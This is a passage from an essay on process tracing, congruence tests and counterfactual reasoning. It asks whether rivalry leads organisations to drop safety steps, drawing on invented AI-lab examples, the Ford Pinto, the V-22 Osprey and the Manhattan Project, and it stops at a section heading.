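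A statement that embarrasses the speaker is usually stronger evidence than one that serves the speaker's interests. In the Chilean case, Lagos and a finance ministry official both credited the president's challenge. Both had an obvious interest in that account, but Fairfield and Charman trusted their knowledge and sincerity enough to give the two interviews a combined weight of 10 decibels. Fairfield and Charman also used an interview with a right-wing deputy, who had much less to gain from saying that the opposition had accepted the reform reluctantly to protect its presidential candidate. Similarly, an executive who admitted that there had been plenty of time for a review would be a better witness than one who blamed the race.

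### A worked example

In an invented case, a historian is trying to determine whether a company dropped a safety review because of rivalry or because managers had promised investors a deadline. The historian starts with even odds and finds three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if mainly rivalry | Probability if mainly the investors' deadline | Ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
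| The company states publicly that competition left no time for the review | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| In an internal email, a manager ties the release date to a rival's launch | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Managers drop the review days after that launch | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| All three together | | | 60 | 17.8 |

The odds are now 60 to 1 in favour of rivalry, or a probability of about 98% if these are the only two possible explanations. Very little of this comes from the public statement, the only one of the three pieces of evidence that outsiders would normally see.

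But multiplying the ratios counts some of the evidence twice. Once the historian has read the email, the timing of the dropped review is less surprising even if the investors' deadline was the real reason, because managers were evidently planning around the rival's launch, perhaps to avoid announcing their own model on the same day. Suppose that, given the email, the probability of dropping the review in those few days is 0.6 under rivalry and 0.4 under the investors' deadline. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the final odds fall from 60:1 to 22.5:1, or 13.5 decibels. Fairfield and Charman stress that a researcher must judge each new find in the light of the evidence already counted. The order in which the evidence is counted doesn't change the correct answer, so a historian who gets a different result by starting with the review has made a mistake.

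Neither result is close to 30 decibels. A reader who initially thought the investors' deadline was 20 times as likely as rivalry would end up favouring rivalry by 3 to 1 using the larger figure, and at about even odds using the smaller one. How the email came to light also matters, because an employee who resigned because of the race is more likely to leak an email about a rival than one about investors. The leaked emails may therefore give a lopsided picture of what managers were discussing.

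### Can anyone justify the numbers?

The political scientist Sherry Zaks criticized Bayesian process tracing in 2021. Fairfield, Andrew Bennett and Charman defended it in a reply, *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021). Bennett returned to the dispute in *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book on the method.

One dispute is about explanations that overlap. Bayes' rule requires explanations that cannot both be true, but real decisions often have several causes. Bennett answers that explanations can share causes and still exclude one another if they combine them differently. An engine may fail because of a dirty spark plug, a blocked fuel line or some of each, and these are three different diagnoses. This is logically right but difficult for historians to apply. Fairfield and Charman themselves acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly where "predominantly"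 one cause ends and "mostly" that cause begins. The word "mainly" in the five explanations is imprecise in the same way.

Another dispute is about how much work the comparisons take. Five explanations form ten pairs, but Bennett points out that a researcher needs only four comparisons for each piece of evidence, between one explanation and each of the others. The other six follow from these, just as a shopper who knows how many peanuts balance a watermelon and how many balance a cantaloupe doesn't need to weigh the two fruits against each other. This saves arithmetic, but the researcher still has to judge how surprising the evidence would be under all five explanations.

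Bennett also points out that a piece of evidence bears on every explanation, because it has some probability under each, even if only as a coincidence. But Zaks's doubts seem strongest about estimating the probability of a coincidence. Zaks argues that even in a textbook murder with a short list of suspects, the answer can depend on a guess, such as how often an innocent suspect happens to drive through the neighbourhood. For AI companies, the equivalent guess is how often managers drop a review when no launch is near, which outsiders seldom know.

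Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They write that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, and that numbers may disguise vagueness "with false precision". They warn that small changes in the numbers can reverse the conclusion when the evidence is mixed. They also found a day or two of intensive workshops too short to teach the method. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Bennett expects that nobody will ever publish a full formal analysis of all the evidence in a case.

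The method is most useful for finding exactly where people disagree. If two historians agree about the email but disagree about the dropped review, they know to check how often the company had dropped reviews before. The rules about specific rival explanations, interested sources and overlapping evidence are worth following even without numbers.

### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in September 1970, is a famous example of a company apparently trading lives for profit. In the usual story, Ford rushed the car out to compete with imports and knew that its fuel tank could burst in a rear-end crash. Ford did nothing because a memo valued a human life at $200,000 and concluded that paying for deaths was cheaper than fixing the car. The law professor Richard Epstein noted in 1980 that "undue haste" was among the public accusations against Ford before its criminal trial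 in Indiana. If the story is true, all five links are present, from fear of a rival to customers being burned.

The memo fails a hoop test, because Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, about three years after the car went on sale. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, and compared costs of $137 million with benefits of $49.5 million, using NHTSA's own estimates of the value of a life. A car company might well send a regulator such a document whether or not it had rushed one of its models, so the memo's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

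Two other well-known sources overlap. The magazine *Mother Jones* made the story famous in 1977. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, was the main witness against the company in a lawsuit over a fatal accident. John Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) notes that Copp told Schwartz he had also been a major source for the magazine. The article therefore adds little evidence beyond Copp's testimony.

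Much of the case against Ford does not depend on the memo. The California Court of Appeal's ruling in the lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), describes crash tests at 21 miles per hour that punctured the Pinto's tank. The results reached the executives who approved production. Engineers in the industry normally redesigned and retested a prototype that failed such a test, but Ford sold the Pinto without doing so. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a crash like the one in the lawsuit. The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims, so this is the version of the facts least favourable to Ford. Even so, it is good evidence that Ford left out a specific safety step.

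It is less clear whether haste was the reason. The court called the Pinto a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering, and wrote that Ford put the tank behind the rear axle because of the styling, although there was little space there to absorb a crash. But Schwartz found documents suggesting that Ford had planned to put the tank above the axle and changed the plan because of difficulties with the hatchback version. Copp testified that management left out the improvements to save money. Copp may have had a grudge against Ford, but a grudge would be as much a reason to accuse Ford of haste as of cost-cutting, so it does little to weaken the testimony that the motive was money.

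The dates also suggest that money mattered more than the launch date. In April 1971, seven months after the car went on sale, managers discussed a report on how much Ford could save by putting off even minimal improvements to its fuel systems. Such a report seems more likely if cost was the obstacle than if the launch date was, by a rough guess of 5 to 1, or 7 decibels. In 1973, Ford added reinforcing side members, which the court priced at $2.40. Retooling a factory takes time, so the delay alone does not rule out haste.

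Rivalry could still have affected safety by pushing Ford to keep the price low. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, and competition from imports is a plausible reason for such a strict price limit. But General Motors faced the same imports, and *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that GM's small car, the Chevrolet Vega, passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed. Competition from imports therefore cannot fully explain the Pinto's weak fuel tank.

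Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They consider the Pinto a routine outcome of separate departments doing their jobs, within a wider network of companies and regulators. This is close to the explanation based on an organisation's own habits. It conflicts with Copp's testimony that top managers knowingly went ahead. The approval records do little to settle the matter, because engineers signed off to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs, as they would have done whether the executives were weighing the danger or merely following procedure. Copp also recalled two engineers complaining, around 1969 and later, that management would not change the design if it cost money. If management refused such changes as a general rule, the refusal was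 a habit as well as a choice.

The evidence that the car was unusually dangerous is mixed. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire each year for every million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for compact and subcompact cars in general. The Pinto's overall death rate was also below the subcompact average, by 8.7% in 1975 and 4.7% in 1976. But for fires after rear-end crashes, a Ford analysis of 1975 to 1980 gave the Pinto a death rate about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. That gap is uncertain because the comparable cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, while the Pintos included later ones that Ford had already improved. The missing redesign therefore probably made one rare kind of accident deadlier in a car that was otherwise about as safe as its competitors.

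## Congruence tests and disciplined counterfactuals

Much of the evidence about the Pinto became public because victims of a crash sued Ford. AI companies keep most of the equivalent documents private, so methods that need less inside evidence are useful. A *congruence test* checks whether a theory's predictions match what happened, without tracing the steps in between. It needs little data, but many theories can match the same outcome. A *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if one thing had been different, helps to show whether the supposed cause mattered.

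### Predict, compare, then doubt the match

The political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett recommend starting with a theory, establishing the facts about the supposed cause, and working out what outcome the theory predicts. If close competition shortens safety testing, a company with a close competitor should test for less time than it planned. The imaginary company that planned eight weeks of testing and stopped after three, just after a rival's launch, fits the prediction, but so far that is only a reason to take the theory seriously.

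The match may be spurious, meaning that something else caused both events. Suppose a big industry conference took place in the fourth week and both companies wanted a new model to show there. The rival's launch and the shortened testing would then coincide without either causing the other.

Rivalry may also lack causal depth, meaning that something else would have produced the same result without it. If the company always stops after three or four weeks, its habit has more causal depth than the rivalry. Or the rivalry may be real but explain little by itself. If managers ignored the rival until investors threatened to move their money to whoever launched first, the investors' threat explains both why the managers feared the rival and why they rushed.

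It is harder to tell whether the rivalry was necessary for the cut in testing. The best evidence against this is a similar case in which testing shrank without a rival. If researchers can't find such a case, they have to imagine one. Even a necessary cause may explain very little. For example, the company also needed electricity to release its model, but that doesn't explain why it did less testing.

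A theory can also match a case because it would match almost any case. "Competition makes companies hurry" fits whether or not a company dropped tests. It may explain the hurry, but explaining the dropped tests requires another factor, such as a shortage of testers or the lack of a regulator.

### Was there an AI arms race in 2020?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) compares military AI with Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Under that definition, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely connected foreign and defence policies, increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 20% to 25%.

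Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and policy, but concluded that there was no AI arms race because military AI failed the test on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that American defence research and development on AI received $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

The 0.7% is a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's criterion is a rate of growth, but the conclusion still holds. If the whole budget would otherwise have grown by 5%, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, to about eight times its previous level, to bring that growth to 10%. The test could therefore miss even a large increase in AI spending, which could have doubled three years in a row, to $40 billion, without pushing the growth of the whole budget above 10%.

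These figures cover a year that ended more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether there is an arms race in 2026. Even at the time, they left out private companies, which made most of the investment in AI.

A negative result is also weak evidence about safety. Scharre warns that the mere perception of a race could lead armed forces to use AI systems before they have fully tested them.

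### Several explanations for one set of facts

A congruence test is more informative when several theories compete to explain the same facts. Haverland (2010), in *If similarity is the challenge*, argues that an explanation is valid to the degree that the evidence fits its implications and does not fit those of its rivals. Blatter (2012), in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, summarizes a version of the method that Blatter and Haverland developed together. The researcher chooses several theories, derives expectations from each, and lists the evidence that confirms or contradicts them. One theory may do best, or a combination may explain more than any one alone.

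The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used a contrast of this kind to study why American leaders escalated the Vietnam War in 1965. They often compared Vietnam with the Korean War and with the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler. Both comparisons favoured using force, so Khong could not tell from the decision to fight which had mattered more. But only the Korean comparison gave leaders reason to fear that attacking too hard might bring China into the war. That fear fits their decision to begin with gradual air strikes instead of heavy bombing, and Khong found support for this explanation in archives and interviews.

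The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, is another case for comparing the five explanations for a lost safety step. A government investigation cited by Scharre found that "schedule pressures" led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people.

| Main explanation | What one would expect | What Scharre reports |
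|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A competitor's progress set the schedule | The programme manager mentioned a funding deadline |
| Another deadline | Testing shrank to meet a date set for some other reason | The manager said that meeting the funding deadline had mattered more than testing as thoroughly as possible |
| The organisation's own habits | The Defense Department took similar short cuts elsewhere | It put the F-35 fighter into production before the first test flight |
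| A hazard nobody understood | Nobody had planned to test for it | The programme had planned 103 tests |
| A choice later blamed on rivals | Officials blamed a rival | The manager blamed the deadline |

The funding deadline fits the evidence best, though habit may also have contributed. The manager's statement is also fairly credible, because it reflects badly on the programme. Someone who tested only the theory that haste causes deaths would have counted the Osprey as support for it, and might then have counted it as evidence about races.

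Some cases test a theory more severely than others. Blatter recommends looking for cases that the dominant theory should explain easily and its competitors should not. For the claim about competition, such a case would be a close and hostile race with no regulator. If developers kept their safety steps there, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If they kept them under a strict regulator, the evidence would be weaker, because the regulator could be the reason.

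### Why a causal claim needs an imaginary case

The claim that rivalry made a company cut its testing implies that the company would have cut less without the rival. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to support such a claim. They can compare the case with other real cases, some of which lacked the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. One case on its own is not enough, because everything that was present before the outcome fits equally well as a cause.

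Comparing real cases still requires counterfactuals. To conclude from Hill and Stein's protein structures that competition lowered quality, we have to assume that the less important proteins would have been no harder to solve if they had been important. Hill and Stein tried to make this assumption believable by including a comparison with publicly funded groups.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, identifies an exception. Saying that a rival's launch was *enough* to end the testing does not tell us what would have happened without the launch, because a promise to investors might also have been enough. If it was, the company would not have tested for longer without the rival, even though the rivalry was real and powerful. A government would need to know this before arranging a truce between companies to save the tests.

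Claims about which cause mattered more require at least two imaginary cases. By Fearon's reasoning, a historian who thinks rivalry mattered more than the investors' deadline should imagine the company with the rival but no deadline, then with the deadline but no rival. If the company would have stopped testing after three weeks in the first case and seven in the second, the historian is right. Nobody can measure those durations, so historians have to argue about which scenario is more plausible.

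Stating the scenario at least lets critics see what to dispute. Stephen Van Evera argued that the First World War would have been much less likely if Europe's leaders had realized that defending was easier than attacking, because they would have felt less need to mobilize first. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have made smaller wars more likely. A critic could similarly reply that an AI company with no rivals might feel less hurried but also have less money for testers.

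### Six criteria for a good counterfactual

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, and Levy acknowledges that people are tempted to invent ones that suit them. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) explains and criticizes each criterion. The table applies the six criteria to the statement "without rivals, this lab would have tested longer".

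| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows | "Without rivals" becomes "if the rival's launch had slipped by two months", and "longer" becomes "at least six of the eight planned weeks" |
| Logical consistency | The supporting assumptions must fit with each other and with the change | Without any rivals, investors might have given the lab less money, so one cannot remove every rival and simply assume the same budget |
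| Historical consistency | Change as few established facts as possible | A software fault delays one launch, and the rest of the industry stays as it was |
| Theoretical consistency | The reasoning must agree with established theory | A lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses complete safety, but a lab that considered its tests useless might still stop early |
| Statistical consistency | The reasoning must agree with established statistical patterns | Hill and Stein found better work where they expected less competition, though among biologists |
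| Projectability | The reasoning must imply something that researchers can check in other real cases | The lab should test for longer when it releases products that have no close competitor |

The answer can depend on how the rival disappears. Virmajoki's example is a breakfast of oatmeal. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten all the oatmeal, there would still have been bread. If a new law had stopped the rival's launch, the law would probably have affected the lab's testing too. A software fault at the rival is a better counterfactual, because it would affect the lab only by removing the competition.

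A famous dispute about logical consistency concerns railways. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century, partly because people would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

Virmajoki thinks the imagined change in a counterfactual need not be possible under the rules that describe the real world. A colony of bacteria that starts at 1,000 and doubles every hour has 4,000 after two hours. It could not have had 8,000 by then, but if it had, it would have reached 16,000 an hour later. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to ask how a lab would behave with no rivals even if no such lab could exist. But nobody knows the rules for labs as well as biologists know the rule for bacteria.

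### How strict should the criteria be?

In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) calls many of the proposed criteria "unrealistic and overly restrictive". Political scientists agree on hardly any theories, so few counterfactuals could meet a requirement to follow from an accepted theory. The most believable changes to history are often accidents, such as an illness or an undelivered message, which no theory of politics covers.

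Lebow is also sceptical of changing one fact and holding everything else constant. Suppose Richard Nixon, who was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, had narrowly won the 1960 presidential election instead of narrowly losing it. He would probably have sent American forces to support the failing invasion of Cuba in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for the Soviet Union to put missiles in, so we can't assume that Nixon would have faced the same crisis in 1962 and bombed the missiles.

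A long chain of events is also unlikely to occur in full, as with the five links. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and founds a new artistic style, which weakens romanticism and then nationalism, so neither the world wars nor the Holocaust happens. Even if each of five steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance.

Lebow lists eight criteria, including versions of Tetlock and Belkin's first four, although his criterion about theory requires little more than stating which theories and findings the argument relies on. The other four mostly concern side effects and later events. Lebow says these criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot prove good ones. He adds that proof matters only for testing a theory, and that for many purposes it is enough for a counterfactual to make people think. But the claim that competition makes developers cut safety is a theory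 to be tested, so the stricter standard is harder to give up here.

Levy takes a middle position. He keeps the requirement for theory but accepts generalizations that apply only under certain conditions, and combines different theories for different steps. He treats statistical consistency and projectability as part of this requirement, and accepts other kinds of evidence where there are no good statistics. This seems right for AI, because there are no established statistics on how long companies test their models when they have no rivals. Requiring such statistics would rule out the question, but a company's own earlier releases might still provide evidence.

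Levy adds other criteria, including a preference for short-term predictions, a comparison with the best opposing counterfactual, and a check on whether later events would have returned history to its original course. For example, many people consider the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 an important cause of the escalation in Vietnam. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along.

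In a crowded industry, if one company's launch had slipped, another company might have launched a week later, and the lab would have hurried just as much. Imagining a delay to only one launch could therefore make rivalry look unimportant when it was widespread. The historian Paul Schroeder suggests asking how much would have had to change for the outcome to be different. If five launches would have had to slip before the lab tested for eight weeks, the pressure came from the whole industry rather than one rival.

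What decision-makers considered at the time also helps in choosing a counterfactual. The historian Niall Ferguson would allow only alternatives that people considered and that appear in surviving records. Lebow and Levy both find this too restrictive, since it would exclude accidents and anything people did not write down. But Levy agrees that the closer people came to choosing differently, the less of history a counterfactual has to change. A board that rejected a longer test by one vote is therefore a much better starting point for a counterfactual than one that never discussed it because the company was running out of money.

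### Questions for every case

Three questions, drawn from these criteria, apply to each of the historical and AI cases.

1. *What is the smallest change that would have removed the rival or the fear of it?* It might be a delayed launch or a correct intelligence report. If several rivals were close, it is also worth asking how many of them would have had to fall behind.
2. *Would the deciders have had other reasons to hurry?* A budget, an election or a promised date might have shortened the testing anyway.
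3. *What evidence bears on the answer?* Useful evidence includes plans made before the rival appeared, options that the deciders narrowly rejected, and what the same organisation did when it had no close rival.

The wording of such questions can affect the answers. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent outcome had become impossible. Logically, the two answers should agree. But when the experts considered the violent alternatives, they thought a different outcome had remained possible for longer. A historian studying a dropped safety test should therefore ask both when dropping it became inevitable and when keeping it became impossible.

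Answers to the second question are usually the least certain, because people rarely record how they would have reasoned in a situation that never arose. But occasionally the rival disappears while the work continues, and the historian can see whether anyone slows down.

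## Fear of a rival and what outlasts it: the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Nazi Germany. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test explosion, and had never come close to building a bomb. Historians can therefore separate the threat trigger from momentum by comparing the years when fear of Germany was strongest with a period when there was no German rival.

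### How fear of Germany started the project

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), which the physicist Leo Szilard helped draft, Einstein warned that this might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He wrote mostly about physics and uranium supplies and mentioned Germany only at the end, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized and that a Berlin institute was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which sped up its work in April 1940 after news arrived of a large uranium programme at the Berlin institute, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

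Two refugee physicists in Britain needed even less evidence of a rival. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realized how to make a bomb. They still argued that Britain should start production quickly, even if it never meant to use the weapon, because a German bomb was possible, no shelter would protect people against one, and the best reply would be the threat of a similar bomb.

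The MAUD Committee (1941), which studied the atomic bomb for the British government, knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a substance useful in nuclear research. It warned that its own approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". It also thought the effort worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would risk being without such a weapon. British scientists were therefore already giving a reason to build the bomb that did not depend on the German threat, four years before Germany's defeat.

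Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Official historians cited by Reed consider that meeting the fundamental decision to proceed. Bush's deputy, James Conant, had said in September that if someone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) argued instead in November that uranium bombs might determine military superiority within a few years. In the main text of its report, the committee discussed Germany only as a bombing target.

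The decision-makers knew almost nothing about their rival. In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that "We may be engaged in a race toward realization", but admitted that he had no indication of the enemy's progress and had taken no definite steps to find out (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Two days later, Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

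The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, was more alarmed. On 22 June he wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and was assuming that German scientists were as capable as American ones. The fear seems genuine, though it also helped Compton's case for more resources. Bush had sent Roosevelt the plan for full-scale production a few days earlier, so Compton's memo cannot have prompted it.

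The threat trigger fits this record well, because decision-makers cited Germany as a reason to hurry before the crash programme began. They were mistaken about Germany's progress. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans were concluding that a bomb would take too much effort to be a high priority. The researcher Haydn Belfield has since used the case to warn people who believe they are in a race.

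Germany was never the only reason for the bomb project. In Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), written that December, the committee in charge described enemy progress as "substantially unknown" and thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead. It even welcomed technical obstacles that both sides would have to overcome, since a longer race would give American industry time to catch up. But the committee also argued that if other nations were going to build atomic power plants, which might produce explosives as a by-product, the United States had to build them too, even if the war ended before a bomb was ready.

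### What the Allies knew, and when

The Allies learned only gradually that the race was over. Wellerstein traces the change through memos, and Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) traces it through the records of American atomic intelligence.

| Date | Who | View of a German bomb |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German programme was not going anywhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | German use of a bomb was unlikely, but this was not a final conclusion |
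| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, Secretary of War | The United States was "probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson, to some of the same congressmen | The United States *had been* in a serious race |
| Around the start of December 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist with the Alsos mission | Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time |
| April 1945 | Groves | The capture of about 1,100 tons of uranium ore seemed to remove any possibility of a German bomb |

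The British could not prove their case. In AIP's *Charles Frank describes keeping track of nuclear work being done in Germany*, Frank, a scientist in British intelligence, recalled that a large German project would probably have shown up in radio traffic, but that an especially secret one might never have used radio. Groves insisted on resolving every remaining doubt. His caution was reasonable given the catastrophic threat, but it was also convenient because, as Wellerstein notes, even a remote possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

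The best evidence came from Alsos, an American mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German atomic research. Its leading members entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists disguised as medical staff in a hospital. The physicists revealed little, but their letters and papers showed that in August 1944 the Germans had neither a working reactor nor a significant amount of separated uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were "about as far as we were in 1940". Many accounts date this conclusion to November, but Houghton writes that Goudsmit did not reach Strasbourg until 3 December.

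The news did affect one decision about how much danger to accept. General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Bush whether the armies should attack sooner, and accept heavier casualties, to end the war before Germany could use a bomb. Bush replied that they could take another couple of years if necessary. Nobody concluded that the American bomb project could slow down too.

### Why the project did not slow down

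If the race with Germany was still the main reason for the project's speed, the pace should have dropped once the leaders stopped believing in a German bomb. The German explanation fails this hoop test for the last months of the project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, testified in 1954 that the scientists there had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany's surrender. If the chance of such an effort was, say, 5% with Germany as the main reason and 90% with some other reason, the evidence favours the other reason by 18 to 1, or about 13 decibels. This does not affect the explanation of how the project started.

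One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did stop. A Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, he left in December 1944 because, as he wrote in 1985, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from that essay, he recalled why others with similar doubts had stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no such scruples and left the use of the bomb to others. He was writing 40 years later, and Wellerstein mentions that other factors may have contributed to Rotblat's departure. But Rotblat had little to gain by giving his colleagues such varied motives.

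"Momentum" therefore covers several causes, and the war with Japan is the most obvious. It gave the leaders a reason to hurry that did not depend on any rival's bomb. They had also considered Japan as a target surprisingly early. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, quotes the minutes of a 5 May 1943 meeting at which the committee in charge generally favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. In April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Several leading scientists were astonished when Makhijani told them about the minutes, because they had believed they were making a bomb to use against Germany, or at least to deter it.

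The minutes suggest that the leaders already had a second use for the bomb in mind, which made it easier to continue when the first disappeared, but they do not show that the race with Germany was a pretence. The committee preferred Japan as a target partly because it thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. That reasoning makes most sense if the committee took German physicists seriously. Makhijani himself calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise", since nobody knew when a bomb would be ready. Groves later recalled Roosevelt asking in December 1944 about using the bomb on Germany, so the question was still open then.

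Money was another reason to continue. In December 1942 the committee expected the programme to cost about $400 million. By the end of the war it had cost about $2 billion, and Congress did not know what most of the money was for. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, but that if it failed, "they won't investigate anything else". In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring relentless criticism. Officials wanted a result before the war ended, whether or not they still needed one, because they feared this scrutiny.

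The Soviet Union was a different kind of rival, because American leaders wanted an advantage over it but did not fear that it would get the bomb first. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. After Strasbourg, the government enlarged Alsos instead of closing it, and Houghton argues that its main task became keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes how 612 American bombers, sent at Groves's request in March 1945, destroyed a uranium works north of Berlin that Soviet troops would otherwise have captured. But Houghton finds that after the war American leaders let much of their atomic intelligence organization fall apart because they thought the Soviets were years, or even decades, away from a bomb.

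Events after Japan surrendered in August 1945 help a little in choosing between these causes. Many scientists left Los Alamos within months, and the wartime pace ended. We would expect this if the war with Japan had driven the pace, but not if competition with the Soviet Union had. Fear of an investigation would also explain it, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the money had bought. The war with Japan seems the strongest single cause, though it is hard to separate from the fear of an investigation.

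### The first reactor

The project's haste affected some safety decisions more than others. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The plan had been to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there, so Fermi proposed using the university site. Compton agreed without asking the university's president, and later explained that the president would have had to refuse.

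This case comes close to showing all five links. Compton believed there was a German rival and thought delay would be harmful. He changed the plan to save time, and so gave up a specific safety measure, distance from a large city. An alternative explanation, that the team needed a quick success to impress engineers reviewing the whole project, cannot easily account for the choice of site, because Groves appointed those engineers on 18 November, two days after construction of the reactor began.

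The added risk was probably small. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. A small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late, so a reactor that is only just able to sustain the reaction speeds up slowly enough for people to control it. Fermi's team ran their reactor at only half a watt and had neutron-absorbing rods ready to stop it. Bush's December report confirms that the team kept the reactor cool for safety.

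That report also contains evidence that haste did not always override safety. The committee had intended to put the much larger production reactors in Tennessee, but now thought this might be unsafe for the surrounding community and considered a more isolated site. The army eventually built them at Hanford, in a thinly populated part of Washington State. Fear of Germany was near its peak, yet the leaders put the more dangerous reactors farther from people. Because they were still choosing the site, a remote one delayed them less than waiting for the forest building would have.

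The committee did weaken one outside restraint. It advised the government to pay for any harm the contractors caused, noting a very slight chance that an accident would destroy all life over a large area. Without that promise, companies might have refused the work, but it also removed some of their financial reason to be careful.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. If they released it faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe calculated that the air would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread.

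A full Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller followed in August 1946, a year after the first explosion. They assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than seemed likely, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains. At the highest temperatures they considered, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could produce those temperatures.

The scientists therefore did not drop this safety step. They made the essential calculation three years before the test, and it delayed nothing, because theorists could work on it while engineers designed factories. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that preference corresponds to an enmity below 1. But secrecy prevented outside physicists from checking the work, which left the question to people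 who wanted the bomb to succeed.

### Fallout from Trinity

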